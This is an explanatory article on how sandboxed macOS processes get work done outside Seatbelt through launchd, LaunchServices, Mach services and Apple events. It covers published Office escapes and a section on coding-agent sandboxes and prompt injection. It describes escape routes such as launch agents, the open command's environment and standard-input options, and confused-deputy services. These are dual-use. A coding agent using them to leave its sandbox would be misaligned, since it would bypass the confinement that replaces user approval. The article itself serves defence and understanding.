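# How sandboxed processes on macOS escape through launchd, LaunchServices and Mach services

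## How a confined process can have work done outside its sandbox

macOS, the operating system of Apple's desktop and laptop computers, includes a mechanism for limiting what a running program can do. Apple's engineers call it Seatbelt. A running program, or process, ordinarily has all the rights of the person who started it: it can read that person's documents, connect to the internet and start more programs. Seatbelt takes some of those rights away. The kernel, the core of the operating system through which every process reaches files and devices, compares each operation a process attempts with a list of rules, the profile, and refuses whatever the profile forbids. Browsers use Seatbelt to confine the code that handles web pages, and Apple requires a sandbox for applications in the Mac App Store. Coding agents use it too. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands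 on a developer's machine; OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of them.)

A sandbox profile restricts a process and the processes it starts. But system services do much of the work on a Mac. These are background programs that open documents, synchronise files or install software at the request of other programs, and each runs under its own profile or none. If a confined process is allowed to send requests to a service, and the service starts a program or changes a file in response, the kernel checks that action against the service's permissions, and the confined process has not violated its own profile.

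Computer scientists call a service in this position a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do what a less privileged caller asks. Its authority is usually justified, but it acts on requests without checking whether the caller could have done the same thing alone.

### What Seatbelt checks

The kernel contains around 300 hooks, points at which it pauses an operation so that a security module can approve or refuse it. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), an overview for developers, describes what happens at a hook. Seatbelt's kernel module translates the attempt into a named operation, such as reading a file. It first checks a platform policy that applies to every process on the machine. If that policy doesn't refuse the operation, the module checks the process's own profile, if there is one. If the operation is refused, the program normally gets an ordinary error, "operation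 not permitted", and continues as best it can.

Each rule in a profile allows or denies an operation, often with a filter that narrows it to one folder or one service name. The profile also sets a default, either allow or deny, for everything the rules leave out. The default matters most when Apple adds services in a new version of macOS, because a deny-default profile blocks them until a rule allows them. In a design document for the Chromium browser, kerrnel and rsesek made roughly this case for explicit profiles, arguing that without them a system update could expand what an attacker might reach and Chromium's developers would not know.

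Finding out what a program needs takes a long time, because Apple's own libraries contact services on its behalf, often in ways its developer never sees. *Sandboxing on macOS* reports that most profiles therefore change over time as people learn which resources the libraries use. So even a deny-default profile tends to contain some permissions that were added to fix something that had stopped working.

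Only the process itself can apply a sandbox profile to a running process, and it cannot remove the profile afterwards. For ordinary applications, system library code does this automatically very early in the launch, using Apple's ready-made profile, the App Sandbox. A developer opts in with an entitlement, which is a permission written into the program's code signature, and can use further entitlements to adjust what the profile allows.

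Programs that need different rules can supply their own profile. One way is sandbox-exec, a deprecated but working command that applies a custom profile to itself and then runs the chosen program in its place. In the developer-forum thread *Restricting child process sandbox*, Apple support engineer Quinn wrote that Apple does not support custom sandboxes and has never publicly documented the profile format, but that some people use it anyway. Apple's own programs also use custom profiles.

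### Which programs inherit a profile

When a sandboxed process starts another program directly, the new process is its child and inherits its profile. Otherwise, a process could shed its restrictions by starting a second copy of itself. The developer who opened the thread with Quinn asked to give a child process a tighter profile than its parent's, and Quinn said no. The developer had also found by experiment that if the parent has a sandbox, the child fails when it tries to set up its own.

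But there are legitimate reasons to give parts of one application different rights. Apple's *Discovering and diagnosing App Sandbox violations* gives the example of an application that takes camera images, processes them with risky code and talks to a network service. If one process does all of that, an attacker who breaks in over the network also gets access to the camera. Apple advises splitting the work among XPC services, login items or helper applications. A helper that the application starts directly would inherit the application's sandbox.

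Those components can have their own permissions because launchd, not the application, starts them. launchd is the first user-space process the kernel starts (process ID 1), and it has been the master launcher of macOS since Mac OS X 10.4, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Who's managing my apps?* (2023) explains. It starts daemons, which serve the whole machine, and agents, which Apple's *Technical Note TN2083* defines as background programs that work for one user. It also starts ordinary applications when another part of the system requests it.

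A program that launchd starts is launchd's child, so it does not inherit the sandbox profile of the process that requested it. It may still have a profile of its own. An application built for the App Sandbox, for example, enters its own sandbox at launch regardless of what requested the launch. But many programs on a Mac have no profile of their own, and these run unconfined when launchd starts them.

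Apple has put conditions on some of these routes. A sandboxed application may install a launch agent through an official programming interface, but according to an answer in *launchctl fails with "Bootstrap failed"*, the agent must then be sandboxed too. A source change published in November 2008 on Apple's site for open-source projects, Mac OS Forge (2008), made launchd consult Seatbelt before creating a job (a program that launchd manages). If the caller's profile denies the operation "job-creation", launchd refuses. This check covers processes that contact launchd directly, but a request can also arrive through an intermediary.

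### Looking up a Mach service

launchd's other role is to introduce programs to one another. Processes on macOS communicate largely through Mach messages, which travel over ports. A port is a message queue in the kernel that many processes can write to and only one can read from, and a process cannot use one without a right that the kernel recognises. To get that right a client generally needs the service's name. A Mach service is a service that other processes find in this way, by name, through launchd. The lookup goes as follows.

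1. The service's configuration file lists its names. launchd reads the file, creates a port for each name and registers it.
2. A client asks launchd for a name. Any process can ask, because, as Quinn (2011), in *The MachService key*, explained, every process inherits from its parent the ability to contact this part of launchd.
3. launchd consults Seatbelt, supplying the client's process number, the service name and the operation mach-lookup. If the client's profile denies it, launchd returns an error and the client gets no port.
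4. If the profile allows it, launchd gives the client a send right, which lets it put messages into the port.
5. The client sends a message. If the service is not yet running, launchd starts it, and the service collects the right to read from the port.

Sources disagree on who creates the port in step 1. According to Computest's *Don't Talk All at Once!*, which is based on reverse engineering, the service creates it and sends launchd a right to it. According to both Apple's *launch(3)* manual page and Quinn, launchd creates it, so Apple's version is the safer one for services declared in a configuration file. On step 5, Sorresso stressed in *The MachService key* that sending the message, not looking up the name, starts the service. A confined process may therefore be able to start a program that isn't running just by sending it a message.

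The check in step 3 came with the same 2008 source change. Apple has since rewritten launchd, but the system log still shows the order of events. In the forum thread *Sandbox denies mach-lookup com.apple.cloudd only when app is launched outside Xcode*, a developer on macOS 26.6.1 posted the traces of a refused lookup. A kernel line gives the application's name and process number, followed by `deny(1) mach-lookup com.apple.cloudd`, where `com.apple.cloudd` is the service behind iCloud data. A matching line from launchd records a "denied lookup" with the service name, the requesting process and error 159, "Sandbox restriction". The application reported only that it could not connect to the iCloud service, which is probably why the developer spent so long comparing signatures and certificates. The application had not loaded Apple's iCloud library at launch, so its profile lacked the usual iCloud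 permissions. Adding one line of code fixed the problem. The entitlements had been correct throughout, so a list of entitlements is an imperfect guide to the profile in force.

A mach-lookup rule on its own controls only which service names a process can look up. Once the client has a service's port, the rule does not filter its requests, whether harmless or dangerous, and a single service may offer dozens of functions. A process can also get a port without looking it up, because another process can send it a port right in a message.

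Most modern services use XPC, Apple's structured messaging system, instead of handling raw Mach messages. Each XPC message is a dictionary of labelled values with fixed types. XPC connections often cross a security boundary, with a sandboxed application at one end and a daemon with full rights over the machine at the other. The daemon therefore has to check which callers it should serve. Computest lists the usual checks, such as whether the caller is sandboxed, who signed it, and whether it holds a particular entitlement. Each service has to make these checks in its own code, and a sandbox profile that permits looking up the service does not make up for a missing check.

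### One application, started two ways

Applications normally start through LaunchServices, the macOS system that opens applications, documents and links, as when a user double-clicks them. Clement (2010), in *What alhorithm does the launcher follow while processing bundle?*, explains that the essential difference from starting a program in a terminal is that LaunchServices contacts launchd, which creates the process. Waisberg (2021), in *Skeletons In The App Sandbox*, describes the steps when the caller is sandboxed. The sandboxed application calls LaunchServices, which contacts a system program named CoreServicesUIAgent over XPC. CoreServicesUIAgent sends a launch request to another system program, runningboardd, which submits a job to launchd, and launchd starts the requested application. If launchd checks only its immediate caller, it checks runningboardd, a trusted system program, instead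 of the sandboxed application that made the original request.

Seatbelt therefore has a separate operation, lsopen, which controls whether a process may open things through LaunchServices. The App Sandbox allows this operation. The quarantine attribute and TCC may still apply later. The quarantine attribute marks a file so that macOS checks it before anyone opens or runs it. TCC asks the user before a program reaches private data or controls another application.

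For example, a terminal shell might run under a profile that allows writing only inside one project folder. From that shell, a user could start a text editor that does not use the App Sandbox, either by running its program file directly or by using "open", Apple's command-line tool for LaunchServices. Using "open" requires the profile to permit lsopen and the related lookups.

| | Run directly from the sandboxed shell | Opened through LaunchServices |
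|---|---|---|
| Parent process | The shell | launchd, process 1 |
| Profile inherited | The shell's | None from the shell |
| Main rule consulted | process-exec: may the shell run this program file? | lsopen: may the requester open things through LaunchServices? |
| Saving a document outside the project folder | The kernel refuses | Works as usual |

The editor is the same in both columns. In *How are child processes sandboxed?*, a developer named Thomas describes finding the same contrast by accident. Thomas had a sandboxed application run a script, which could not write its file. Thomas then had it launch another application with "open", and that second application was not sandboxed. The accepted reply explained that the launched application is not a child of the one that requested it. The person who replied thought that "open" itself still runs inside the sandbox, which fits the rule that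 child processes inherit their parent's sandbox.

The change of parent has visible side effects even without a sandbox. In *Provide a mach run option to launch the browser*, haik wanted Firefox developers to be able to start test builds through "open". When they started the browser from a terminal, the camera permission dialog showed Terminal as the program asking for access. With "open", it showed the browser, but the browser's printed output no longer reached the terminal.

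The change of parent makes later investigation harder. In *Building a useful process tree*, Bradley presents a standard process tree in which Chrome, Calculator and Terminal all appear under launchd, with no indication of what caused each to start. macOS does record separately which application is responsible for a process. Quinn confirmed this in *?? > launchd > xpc > new_program* but knew of no public interface for reading the record, so a monitoring tool that relies on parentage alone can't trace activity past the point where a process left its sandbox.

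A confined process can also use another program's permissions by sending it Apple events, which are messages that let one application script or control another. For instance, an Apple event can tell a mail program to create a draft. The receiving application carries out the instruction under its own permissions, subject in many cases to a TCC prompt, and no new process needs to start.

### Permitted requests, missing checks and memory errors

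Reports of sandbox escapes often lump together failures with quite different causes, and the cause determines who can repair them.

Sometimes the profile permits the request by design. In *App launched from Sandboxed app is not sandboxed. Security flaw ?*, a developer had a sandboxed application open a second application, which had its own, wider permissions. The launcher's restrictions did not carry over, and the developer asked whether this was a flaw. A respondent answered that macOS treats the launch as if the user had double-clicked, and that only "a stickler" would call it a flaw, because a sandboxed program could also tell its user to paste a dangerous command into Terminal. I don't think that comparison is convincing when no user is involved, because the program then chooses what to open, not a person double-clicking.

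This behaviour stops only when whoever wrote the profile removes the permission. An update from Apple will not change it, because it is not a bug.

In other cases the service fails to check its caller, or checks the wrong one. Computest found an example in smd, the daemon that manages login items and installs helper tools with full administrative rights. smd checked whether the caller was entitled to ask, but it read the caller's identity from the connection, where a message from a more privileged process could have replaced it. An unprivileged caller could therefore pass the check and install a helper with full rights, without the user's authorisation. Computest's demonstration worked from inside the App Sandbox, but only for an application built with the helper already inside it, so it would not have helped an attacker who had hijacked a browser process. In macOS 13.4, Apple changed smd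 to read the identity from the message itself. Computest complained that Apple had fixed only this daemon and left the underlying design unchanged.

A service can also have a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a malformed message overwrite parts of its memory. An attacker who exploits one may be able to run code inside the service with all its rights, instead of only asking it to act. Checking the caller carefully may not help if the error is in the code that reads the message. XPC removes some of this risk because developers no longer have to write their own code to unpack most messages, where such errors are common.

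Apple can fix a missing check or a memory error in a service with an update. A sandbox profile that denies lookup of the service protects against both kinds of flaw before anyone has discovered them, at least for attacks that begin with that lookup. This is the main argument for keeping the list of permitted services short.

### Why coding agents depend on this

A coding agent's sandbox mostly confines the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start, but the built-in file tools and several kinds of helper process run outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs Codex runs, such as package managers and test suites, also inherit its sandbox restrictions.

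Such commands may be bad because the model is mistaken about what a command does or what the user wanted. They may also result from prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as an attempt to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions, for example through text hidden in a file that the assistant reads. A sandbox applies the same limits in both cases. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the boundary on the running process, so the boundary holds whatever the model chose to run. The boundary also covers the process's children, but it doesn't cover a program that launchd starts at the process's request.

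The consequences are worse for coding agents than for ordinary applications because the sandbox often replaces a person's approval. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the sandbox is expected to contain them. OpenAI likewise presents its sandbox as a way to spare users from confirming every low-risk step. If a command can cause an unconfined program to start, that program runs outside the sandbox profile, and nobody has reviewed the command that triggered it.

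A confined process can have work done outside its sandbox even when its developer never intended an escape. For example, a test suite that opens its report in the browser when it finishes uses LaunchServices in the same way as a hostile script would. Claude Code blocks Apple events by default, and Anthropic warns that allowing them lets commands start other applications unsandboxed, with no user prompt.

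A tight profile is also harder to write for an agent than for a browser. A browser's developers wrote or chose the code they confine, so they can work out which services it uses. An agent may run any compiler, package manager or login tool that a project needs, and some of these fail without a particular system service. Each failure puts pressure on the profile's authors to permit another lookup.

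When Anthropic announced sandboxing for Claude Code, it promised that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its documentation now describes the sandbox as a way of reducing risk that is "not a complete isolation boundary". The current wording is the accurate one, because how much isolation a user gets on macOS depends on which services the sandbox profile lets a process reach and what those services will do at its request.

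## Apple events and the 2011 flaw in Apple's predefined profiles

In September 2011 the security company Core Security told Apple that a program running under one of Apple's own "no network" profiles could still reach the network by sending an Apple event to an application outside the sandbox. Apple replied that it saw no security implications, because its documentation had never promised to block Apple events. It later said that a profile restricts only the process running under it. This is roughly how Seatbelt works, but the description can mislead.

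### What Core Security reported

Apple shipped a few predefined sandbox profiles that developers could select by name. They are older than the App Sandbox and separate from it. According to *State of the Sandbox* (2019), sandboxing arrived with Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007, and for years Apple was almost the only user of custom profiles. The App Sandbox followed with 10.7 in 2011.

Core Security's *Apple OS X Sandbox Predefined Profiles Bypass* (2011), based on research by Anibal Sacco and Matias Eissler, named two affected profiles, kSBXProfileNoNetwork and kSBXProfileNoInternet, and mentioned others without naming them. The flaw, CVE-2011-1516, affected versions 10.5 to 10.7. Core listed version 10.4, which had no sandbox, as safe.

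Core tested the no-network profile with a small program that tried to contact a web server. The kernel refused the connection. The program then used an Apple event to have an unconfined application run a second copy of the program, and the second copy connected. The profile forbade networking but let the process send Apple events to applications that could use the network, and any of these could serve as a confused deputy.

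Sandbox inheritance worked, but the sandboxed process had not created the second copy, so the copy had no restrictions to inherit. The repair therefore belonged in the profile's rules, not in the kernel's treatment of child processes. NIST's *CVE-2011-1516*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is a little misleading because it states that the profiles "do not propagate restrictions to all created processes", which suggests that inheritance failed. It also describes the events as going to launchd, as does Core's own text, although Core's demonstration sent them to an ordinary application.

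Charlie Miller had shown something similar at the Black Hat Japan conference in 2008, where he named several processes that Apple sandboxed by default and demonstrated a way around the restrictions. According to Core, Miller's method wrote a script to disk and got launchd to run it, while Core's needed no file. Apple later restricted Apple events in the profiles Miller had named, but not in the generic ones. Core thought this especially unfortunate because developers would treat the generic profiles as examples and copy their rules.

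Core corresponded with Apple for about a month. Apple first answered that it had never promised in its documentation to block Apple events, and that for the no-network profile it guaranteed only that "all sockets-based networking is prohibited" (a socket is the endpoint through which a program uses the network). Core replied that its demonstration ended with a program using a socket. On 18 October Apple said it was considering changing the documentation to state explicitly that the restrictions apply only to the sandboxed process. Core published on 10 November.

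It is less clear whether Apple ever changed the profiles. Acunetix's *Apple Mac OS X Predefined Sandbox Profiles Security Bypass Vulnerability* records no patch for at least a year after disclosure, but a scanner vendor's catalogue entry is not strong evidence.

### How an Apple event reaches its target

Apple events are sent as Mach messages. Free Pascal's *AEMach* (2009), a translation of one of Apple's header files that keeps Apple's comments, describes a public port on which each process receives events from other applications. If the system can't find the target's port, the sender gets error -600, "process not found".

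The appleeventsd daemon has coordinated most Apple event traffic since Mac OS X 10.8, according to Apple's manual page (2012). HackTricks' security reference *macOS Apple Events* explains that an application that can receive events gives the daemon its port, and a sender requests that port from the daemon.

The target then receives the message and passes it to a handler, a function that the target's developer wrote and registered for that kind of event. According to Apple's overview, the handler extracts the data from the event, performs the action and returns a result if the sender needs one.

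The handler is the target's code and runs in the target's process, so the target acts with its own authority. If a script requests the contents of a mailbox from Mail, the only file access the kernel handles is Mail reading its own files.

An Apple event can add to its target's authority but not restrict it. In *Secure Automation Techniques in OS X*, a talk at Apple's developer conference, Nebel and Soghoian (2012) explained that the system looks for file references inside events and extends the target's sandbox to cover those files. It does not do this for a path written as plain text, which they considered too easy to abuse. A sender can't attach its own profile to an event and have the target work within it.

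### What macOS checks now

macOS now has several controls on Apple events. They answer different questions, and passing one doesn't get a sender past the others.

| Control | Applies to | Question | When it is decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt's appleevent-send rule | Processes whose profile restricts sending | May this process send events to this application? | At sending |
| Temporary-exception entitlement | Applications in the App Sandbox | Is the target on the sender's list? | List fixed at signing, applied at sending |
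| Scripting-targets entitlement | Applications in the App Sandbox | Does the command belong to a group the sender listed? | List fixed at signing, applied at sending |
| TCC consent | Applications with or without a sandbox | Has the user let this application control that one? | First attempt, then from the stored answer |

#### The Seatbelt rule

The App Sandbox lets an application receive Apple events from any sender and send them to itself. By default, it can't send them to any other application, even a sandboxed one. The restriction exists because, as Nebel and Soghoian put it, Apple events "make a great way to escape the sandbox". An application that can instruct the Finder can get around file restrictions, and one that can instruct Safari can get around network restrictions. Nebel and Soghoian also named Terminal, which will run a script on request.

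According to HackTricks, a sandboxed process needs both the appleevent-send permission and a mach-lookup permission for the service that appleeventsd registers to send Apple events. A custom profile that denies by default therefore blocks Apple events unless its author adds both. Coding agents also have to choose whether to allow Apple events. Codex has automation permissions for this, and Claude Code has a setting called allowAppleEvents.

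The check seems to happen in more than one place. In the developer-forum thread *How to enable AppleScript between Parent and Child applications within sandbox*, a developer's logs show appleeventsd testing the appleevent-send rule against the destination application. A separate log entry for the target records a refusal because the sender lacked the entitlement.

#### The two entitlements

Apple provides two entitlements for applications that have good reasons to control others. The older one is the temporary exception. Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* describes it as a list of target applications to which the sender may send any event. Nebel and Soghoian disliked it because it doesn't limit which events can be sent. An application that needs Mail only to compose a message could also collect every address in the user's mailboxes.

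The scripting-targets entitlement, introduced in 10.8, is narrower. The developer of a scriptable application sorts its commands into access groups, and the entitlement lists the groups that the sending application requests. Mail's "compose" group, for example, covers creating and editing an outgoing message. Apple deliberately excluded the command that sends the message because it thought sending should be up to the user. This entitlement is the most precise of the controls because it limits what the target will do for a particular caller, a restriction that was missing in 2011.

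Scripting-targets works only where developers have defined suitable access groups, and often they haven't. Squires, a developer who wanted to script Apple's System Events application after Mojave, first used the temporary exception, but Apple rejected the app from the Mac App Store. Squires then looked into scripting-targets and found that System Events offered a single access group, for window positions. Going by conversations with developers, Quinn wrote in *Mac App Store review policy for Apple Event temporary exception entitlements* that reviewers rarely approve temporary exceptions. App review therefore limits the use of these exceptions, but not in software people install from outside the Mac App Store.

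Apple also deliberately lets a sandboxed application ask the system to run a script outside the sandbox, without an entitlement, if the script is in a special folder for that application. The application can read the folder but can't write to it, so a script should be there only because the user put it there. This design is reasonable, but it is safe only if the folder stays unwritable from inside the sandbox. Quinn, in *Implementing Script Attachment in a Sandboxed App*, warned developers that Apple intends this for users' own scripts and not as a general way around the sandbox.

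#### The consent prompt

macOS Mojave added the TCC prompt in 2018, and Apple's concern this time was privacy. Martel, Yancey and Jacobson (2018), in *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security*, explained that Mojave would stop other applications from reading Mail's database directly. But Mail can read its own database and is scriptable, so an application could have got the same data by asking Mail. The prompt closes that gap by making the user approve one application's control of another.

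Each answer to the prompt covers one pair of applications. Scripting OS X's *Avoiding AppleScript Security and Privacy Requests* (2020) explains that later events go through silently if the user agreed and fail with error -1743 if the user declined. Approval is therefore broader than the prompt makes obvious, because a user who lets an application read one Finder window also approves any later events it sends to the Finder.

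The Eclectic Light Company explains that TCC decides access through a chain of attribution, so a command-line tool running in Terminal gets the same access as other tools running there. If a user once let Terminal control the Finder for a harmless script, a coding agent's command in Terminal can probably control it too, without a prompt. Only the Seatbelt rule can then block the command.

Squires's experience shows that consent doesn't replace the sandbox permission. Squires added the explanatory text that the prompt requires, but the script's events still failed with error -600 and a message that System Events wasn't running, although Squires was sure it was. Adding the sandbox entitlement solved the problem. Since -600 is the error for a missing port, I suspect the sandbox kept the sender from getting the port at all, which would also explain the unhelpful message.

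### Starting an application and controlling one

Martel and colleagues listed exceptions to the consent rule. An application may open a document in its default application, open a web address in its default handler, or open another application without asking the user. They described these events as not particularly privacy-sensitive, which is fair if the concern is one application reading another's data, but less reassuring if a confined process might get another application to act for it.

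Quinn told a developer in *Programmatically passing files to Final Cut via Apple Events* that an ordinary application can freely send "open this document" events, but one in the App Sandbox can't. Apple expects sandboxed applications to use NSWorkspace, a programming interface to LaunchServices, instead. So the lsopen rule governs launching other applications, and appleevent-send governs controlling them.

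A profile that denies appleevent-send and permits lsopen therefore lets a process start other programs without a consent prompt, though it can't script them afterwards. A profile that permits appleevent-send and denies lsopen may not stop a process from launching programs, because an event can itself start its target. The developer Felix Schwarz tested the second beta of Mojave and found that macOS launched the target before showing the prompt, even when the user had already refused consent. Refusing consent in that beta prevented control of the target but not its launch, though Apple may have changed this since.

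Launching an application isn't always a lesser power than sending it Apple events. Opening a web address makes the browser contact a server the requester chose, and the address can contain data. A process whose profile blocks network access but permits lsopen can therefore cause some network traffic without needing consent.

### Does a profile limit only its own process?

Taken literally, Apple's description of a profile as limited to its own process was nearly correct. It left out that child processes inherit the profile. In Core's test, the kernel refused the one connection that the confined process attempted itself. It's hard to see how Seatbelt could enforce anything broader. For every service that does work for other programs, macOS would have to trace each action back to the program that requested it, then apply that program's limits to another process.

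People choose a profile called "no network" so that they can run code they don't trust and be sure it can't send their files anywhere, whichever process opens the socket. Core's test showed that they couldn't be sure of this, so Apple's claim that there were no security implications was wrong. Apple's own decisions support this conclusion. It had already restricted Apple events in the profiles Miller criticised, and it blocked them by default in the App Sandbox. Its engineers defended that block the following year as a way to prevent escapes.

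The 2011 flaw was in a profile that Apple wrote and named, not in the kernel's enforcement of it. A rule against sending Apple events would have blocked the method Core found, but the profile's name would still have been inaccurate, because other services could still have used the network on a caller's behalf. When the maker of a coding agent says that sandboxed commands have no network access, it is safest to assume only that those commands can't open connections themselves. Whether they can get a browser to open one depends on what else the profile permits.

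## Microsoft Office, launch agents and the open command, 2018 to 2022

Microsoft Word for the Mac runs in the App Sandbox, but Microsoft gave it an entitlement to create files in almost any folder the user could write to, provided the file's name began with `~$`. In August 2018 Adam Chester of the security company MDSec showed that this was enough to run a program outside the sandbox. Researchers found several more escapes over the next four years. In each case Word's own process did only what its profile allowed, and another program carried out the remaining steps.

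### Why Word had the exception

Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate repetitive work. Attackers have used them since the 1990s because a victim only has to open a document and agree to run its macros. On Windows, Microsoft can isolate Office in a virtual machine. Microsoft's *Uncovering a macOS App Sandbox escape vulnerability* (2022) explains that the Mac has no equivalent, so Office for Mac relies on the App Sandbox.

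In MDSec's *Escaping the Sandbox*, Chester first set out to find which process runs a macro. Chester wrote a macro that tried to load a nonexistent library and watched Word in a debugger. The request came from Word itself, so a macro runs with all of Word's restrictions and permissions.

The file-name exception was one of those permissions. While a document is open, Office keeps a temporary file whose name starts with the same two characters, usually in the document's folder. The App Sandbox normally gives an application access to the file the user picked, but not to other files in the same folder. Without an exception, Word would have to ask the user's permission each time it saved a temporary file. Microsoft has kept the rule for backward compatibility.

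Microsoft wrote the rule as a temporary exception entitlement, a type that also lets some applications send Apple events. The rule covered ordinary files and checked only their names, not their folders or contents. Excel had an identical rule, and Chester found that the escape worked in every Office 2016 application that supports macros.

### Launch agents as delayed execution

A launch agent is a background program that launchd runs for one user. A small configuration file specifies the program to start, any arguments to pass and when to run it. When a user logs in, launchd reads the files in the LaunchAgents folder inside that user's Library folder and starts the programs they describe. Plenty of ordinary software, such as update checkers and file-synchronisation tools, relies on launch agents.

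The exception in Word's sandbox profile matched files by name, but launchd identified launch agents by their folder and contents. A macro could therefore write a valid launch agent under a name that the profile allowed. At the next login, launchd would start the program specified in the agent as its own child, so the program would not inherit Word's profile.

launchd's job-creation check did not help, because Word never asked launchd for anything. It left a file on disk, and by the next login it might not even be running. launchd treated a file in that folder as the user's own instruction, whichever process had written it. For a sandboxed process, permission to write a launch agent therefore amounts to permission to run a program of its choice later, without the sandbox.

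The delay gives little protection. Many people restart their computers regularly, and Chester noted that code inside the sandbox could also force a logout. Attackers soon copied the method. Objective-See, which publishes research and free tools for Mac security, analysed a malicious Word document from 2018 that was disguised as interview questions from a Bitcoin magazine. The document reused Chester's launch agent, including its label, and forced a logout.

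Microsoft responded quickly by denying Office write access to two folders, LaunchAgents and Application Scripts. Application Scripts holds the user's own scripts that a sandboxed application may run outside its sandbox. The file-name exception had made that folder writable.

The exception stayed, so Word could still write suitably named files almost everywhere else. The fix worked only if Microsoft had listed every dangerous folder and no other program would write to those folders on Word's behalf.

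### Login items and a second program that writes files

Patrick Wardle of Objective-See showed in 2020 that another program would do so. He started with login items, the list of things macOS opens after login, to which code running inside Word's sandbox could add an entry. At the next login, macOS opened the entry outside the sandbox, although the parent process in Wardle's test was loginwindow, the program that manages logins, rather than launchd.

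A login item was less useful to an attacker than a launch agent because it couldn't pass arguments to the program it started. That program also couldn't be the attacker's own, because macOS Catalina had begun blocking downloaded software that Apple had not notarised, a process that includes scanning for malicious content. The attacker could therefore start only Apple's own programs, without arguments.

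But a login item can also be a document, which macOS opens in the default application for its type. Wardle used an archive. Apple's Archive Utility, acting as a confused deputy, unpacked it outside the sandbox and created a launch agent in the folder that Microsoft had closed to Word. The launch agent ran at the following login. This didn't break Microsoft's rule, because Word itself never wrote to the folder.

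Wardle combined this with CVE-2019-1457, a separate Office flaw that let some macros run without a warning. It affected users who had chosen to disable all macros without notification, which was supposed to be the strictest setting. For these users, opening a document was enough to start the sequence.

Microsoft told Wardle that the rest of the problem was "on the Apple side", and Wardle agreed. Apple changed the behaviour in macOS 10.15.3, which Apple (2020) released on 28 January, but did not mention the change at first. After Wardle raised the matter, Apple added an acknowledgement to its security notes and said the issue did not qualify for a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's decision two years later to assign a CVE to another escape from the same sandbox. Because the earlier escape has no CVE, a count of CVEs understates how often people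 have escaped the sandbox.

### What the open command let a caller choose

Wardle's method needed the user to log in again. According to Microsoft, several blog posts in 2020 described a method that worked immediately, using the "open" command to have LaunchServices start an application outside the sandbox.

LaunchServices opens only applications registered with it, so a caller can't use it to run an arbitrary command-line tool. An attacker needs a registered application that will run the attacker's commands. Microsoft's offensive security team, which tests the company's own products by attacking them, considered Terminal and the Python application that macOS then included.

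The first attempts failed because macOS had put the quarantine attribute on the scripts that sandboxed Word created, and both Terminal and Python would not run them. The quarantine check blocked these attempts even though the launch rule was permissive.

The team then looked for other ways to influence Terminal. Terminal starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell reads a settings file that can contain commands. Word couldn't create a file with the required name because its profile didn't allow it, but Archive Utility could. The team ran its commands outside the sandbox this way, without waiting for another login.

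In October 2021 the security company Perception Point published a version, CVE-2021-30864, that did not need Word's file-name exception. Every application in the App Sandbox has a private folder, called a container, where it may create files with any name. The "open" tool also let its caller set environment variables, which are values a program reads to find, for example, the user's home folder. A sandboxed application could therefore put a settings file in its container and make an unconfined shell use the container as its home folder and load that file. The flaw was in letting the caller set another program's environment variables, since a shell is supposed to load settings from the user's home folder.

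Apple fixed Perception Point's flaw in macOS Monterey. Microsoft found that its own archive method had also stopped working, because Archive Utility now unpacked the file into the Downloads folder, where the shell doesn't look for settings.

### CVE-2022-26706

With both settings-file methods blocked, Microsoft's team went through the remaining options of "open". One let the caller connect a file to the standard input of the program being launched, the stream from which a program reads typed text or text from another program.

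Python would refuse a quarantined script that it opened as a file, but the quarantine attribute belongs to the file and does not carry over to text sent through standard input. In Microsoft's test, Python ran such text as a child of launchd, without Word's sandbox profile. This did not require a malfunction in Python, which could not determine where its input came from.

The flaw was that LaunchServices let a sandboxed caller choose the launched application's input. The launch was allowed because the caller was opening an ordinary application, and the quarantine check protected against opening an untrusted file. Neither safeguard covered a trusted application that reads untrusted instructions as though a person had typed them.

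Microsoft reported the flaw to Apple in October 2021. Apple fixed it on 16 May 2022, and Microsoft published the details on 13 July. Arsenii Kostromin had independently found a similar technique. Microsoft says it shares the credit with Kostromin, although the advisory that Apple emailed on the day of the fix names only him.

Apple's advisory (2022) lists the flaw under LaunchServices and describes the fix as "additional sandbox restrictions on third-party applications". Apple fixed it in macOS Monterey 12.4 and Big Sur 11.6.6, and also in the systems for iPhones, iPads, Apple Watches and Apple TVs (GCVE, 2022). Microsoft demonstrated the escape only on the Mac, so Apple probably patched the other systems because they share code with macOS.

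Apple's wording is brief, but it suggests that Apple limited what a sandboxed third-party application may request. It doesn't suggest that Apple changed which process starts the new program, or made that program inherit the requesting application's sandbox profile. Sandboxed applications can still open other applications through LaunchServices.

### Why the dependence remained

Apple has a good reason to leave that ability in place. When someone clicks a link in a Word document, Word asks LaunchServices to open a browser. If the browser inherited Word's sandbox profile, it might be unable to read its own settings or save a download. Every other application that a sandboxed program opens would have the same problem. If Apple refused all such requests, ordinary links would stop working.

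Apple and Microsoft instead restricted particular things that a sandboxed caller could supply. Microsoft blocked Office from writing to two folders. Apple then restricted login items, environment variables and standard input as researchers reported each one. None of the published methods work on an updated Mac. But launchd and LaunchServices continued to start unsandboxed programs at the request of sandboxed ones, so the fixes covered only the inputs that Apple knew a caller could influence.

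Microsoft's team got from one escape to the next largely by reading the manual for Apple's `open` command. This suggests that checking every option of the command after the first report would have been worth the effort for both Apple and Microsoft, though it doesn't prove that more options allow an escape.

Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025) describes a later escape that came from work on Office macros but used a different mechanism. It exploited a flaw, found in April 2024, in security-scoped bookmarks, the records that let a sandboxed application reopen files the user previously chose. The flaw could affect any sandboxed application that used these bookmarks, though an attack through Office would have been complex and needed macros enabled. Apple fixed the flaw on 31 March 2025.

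### Detecting an escape

Microsoft recommends installing Apple's updates and watching for the behaviour common to these escapes, rather than for one particular exploit. Its defensive team trained detection models on its offensive team's first method, covering any application that used LaunchServices similarly. Microsoft reports that the same models later detected the standard-input method before Apple had fixed it. This is encouraging, but both methods came from the same team, and Microsoft's account also promotes the security product that contains the models.

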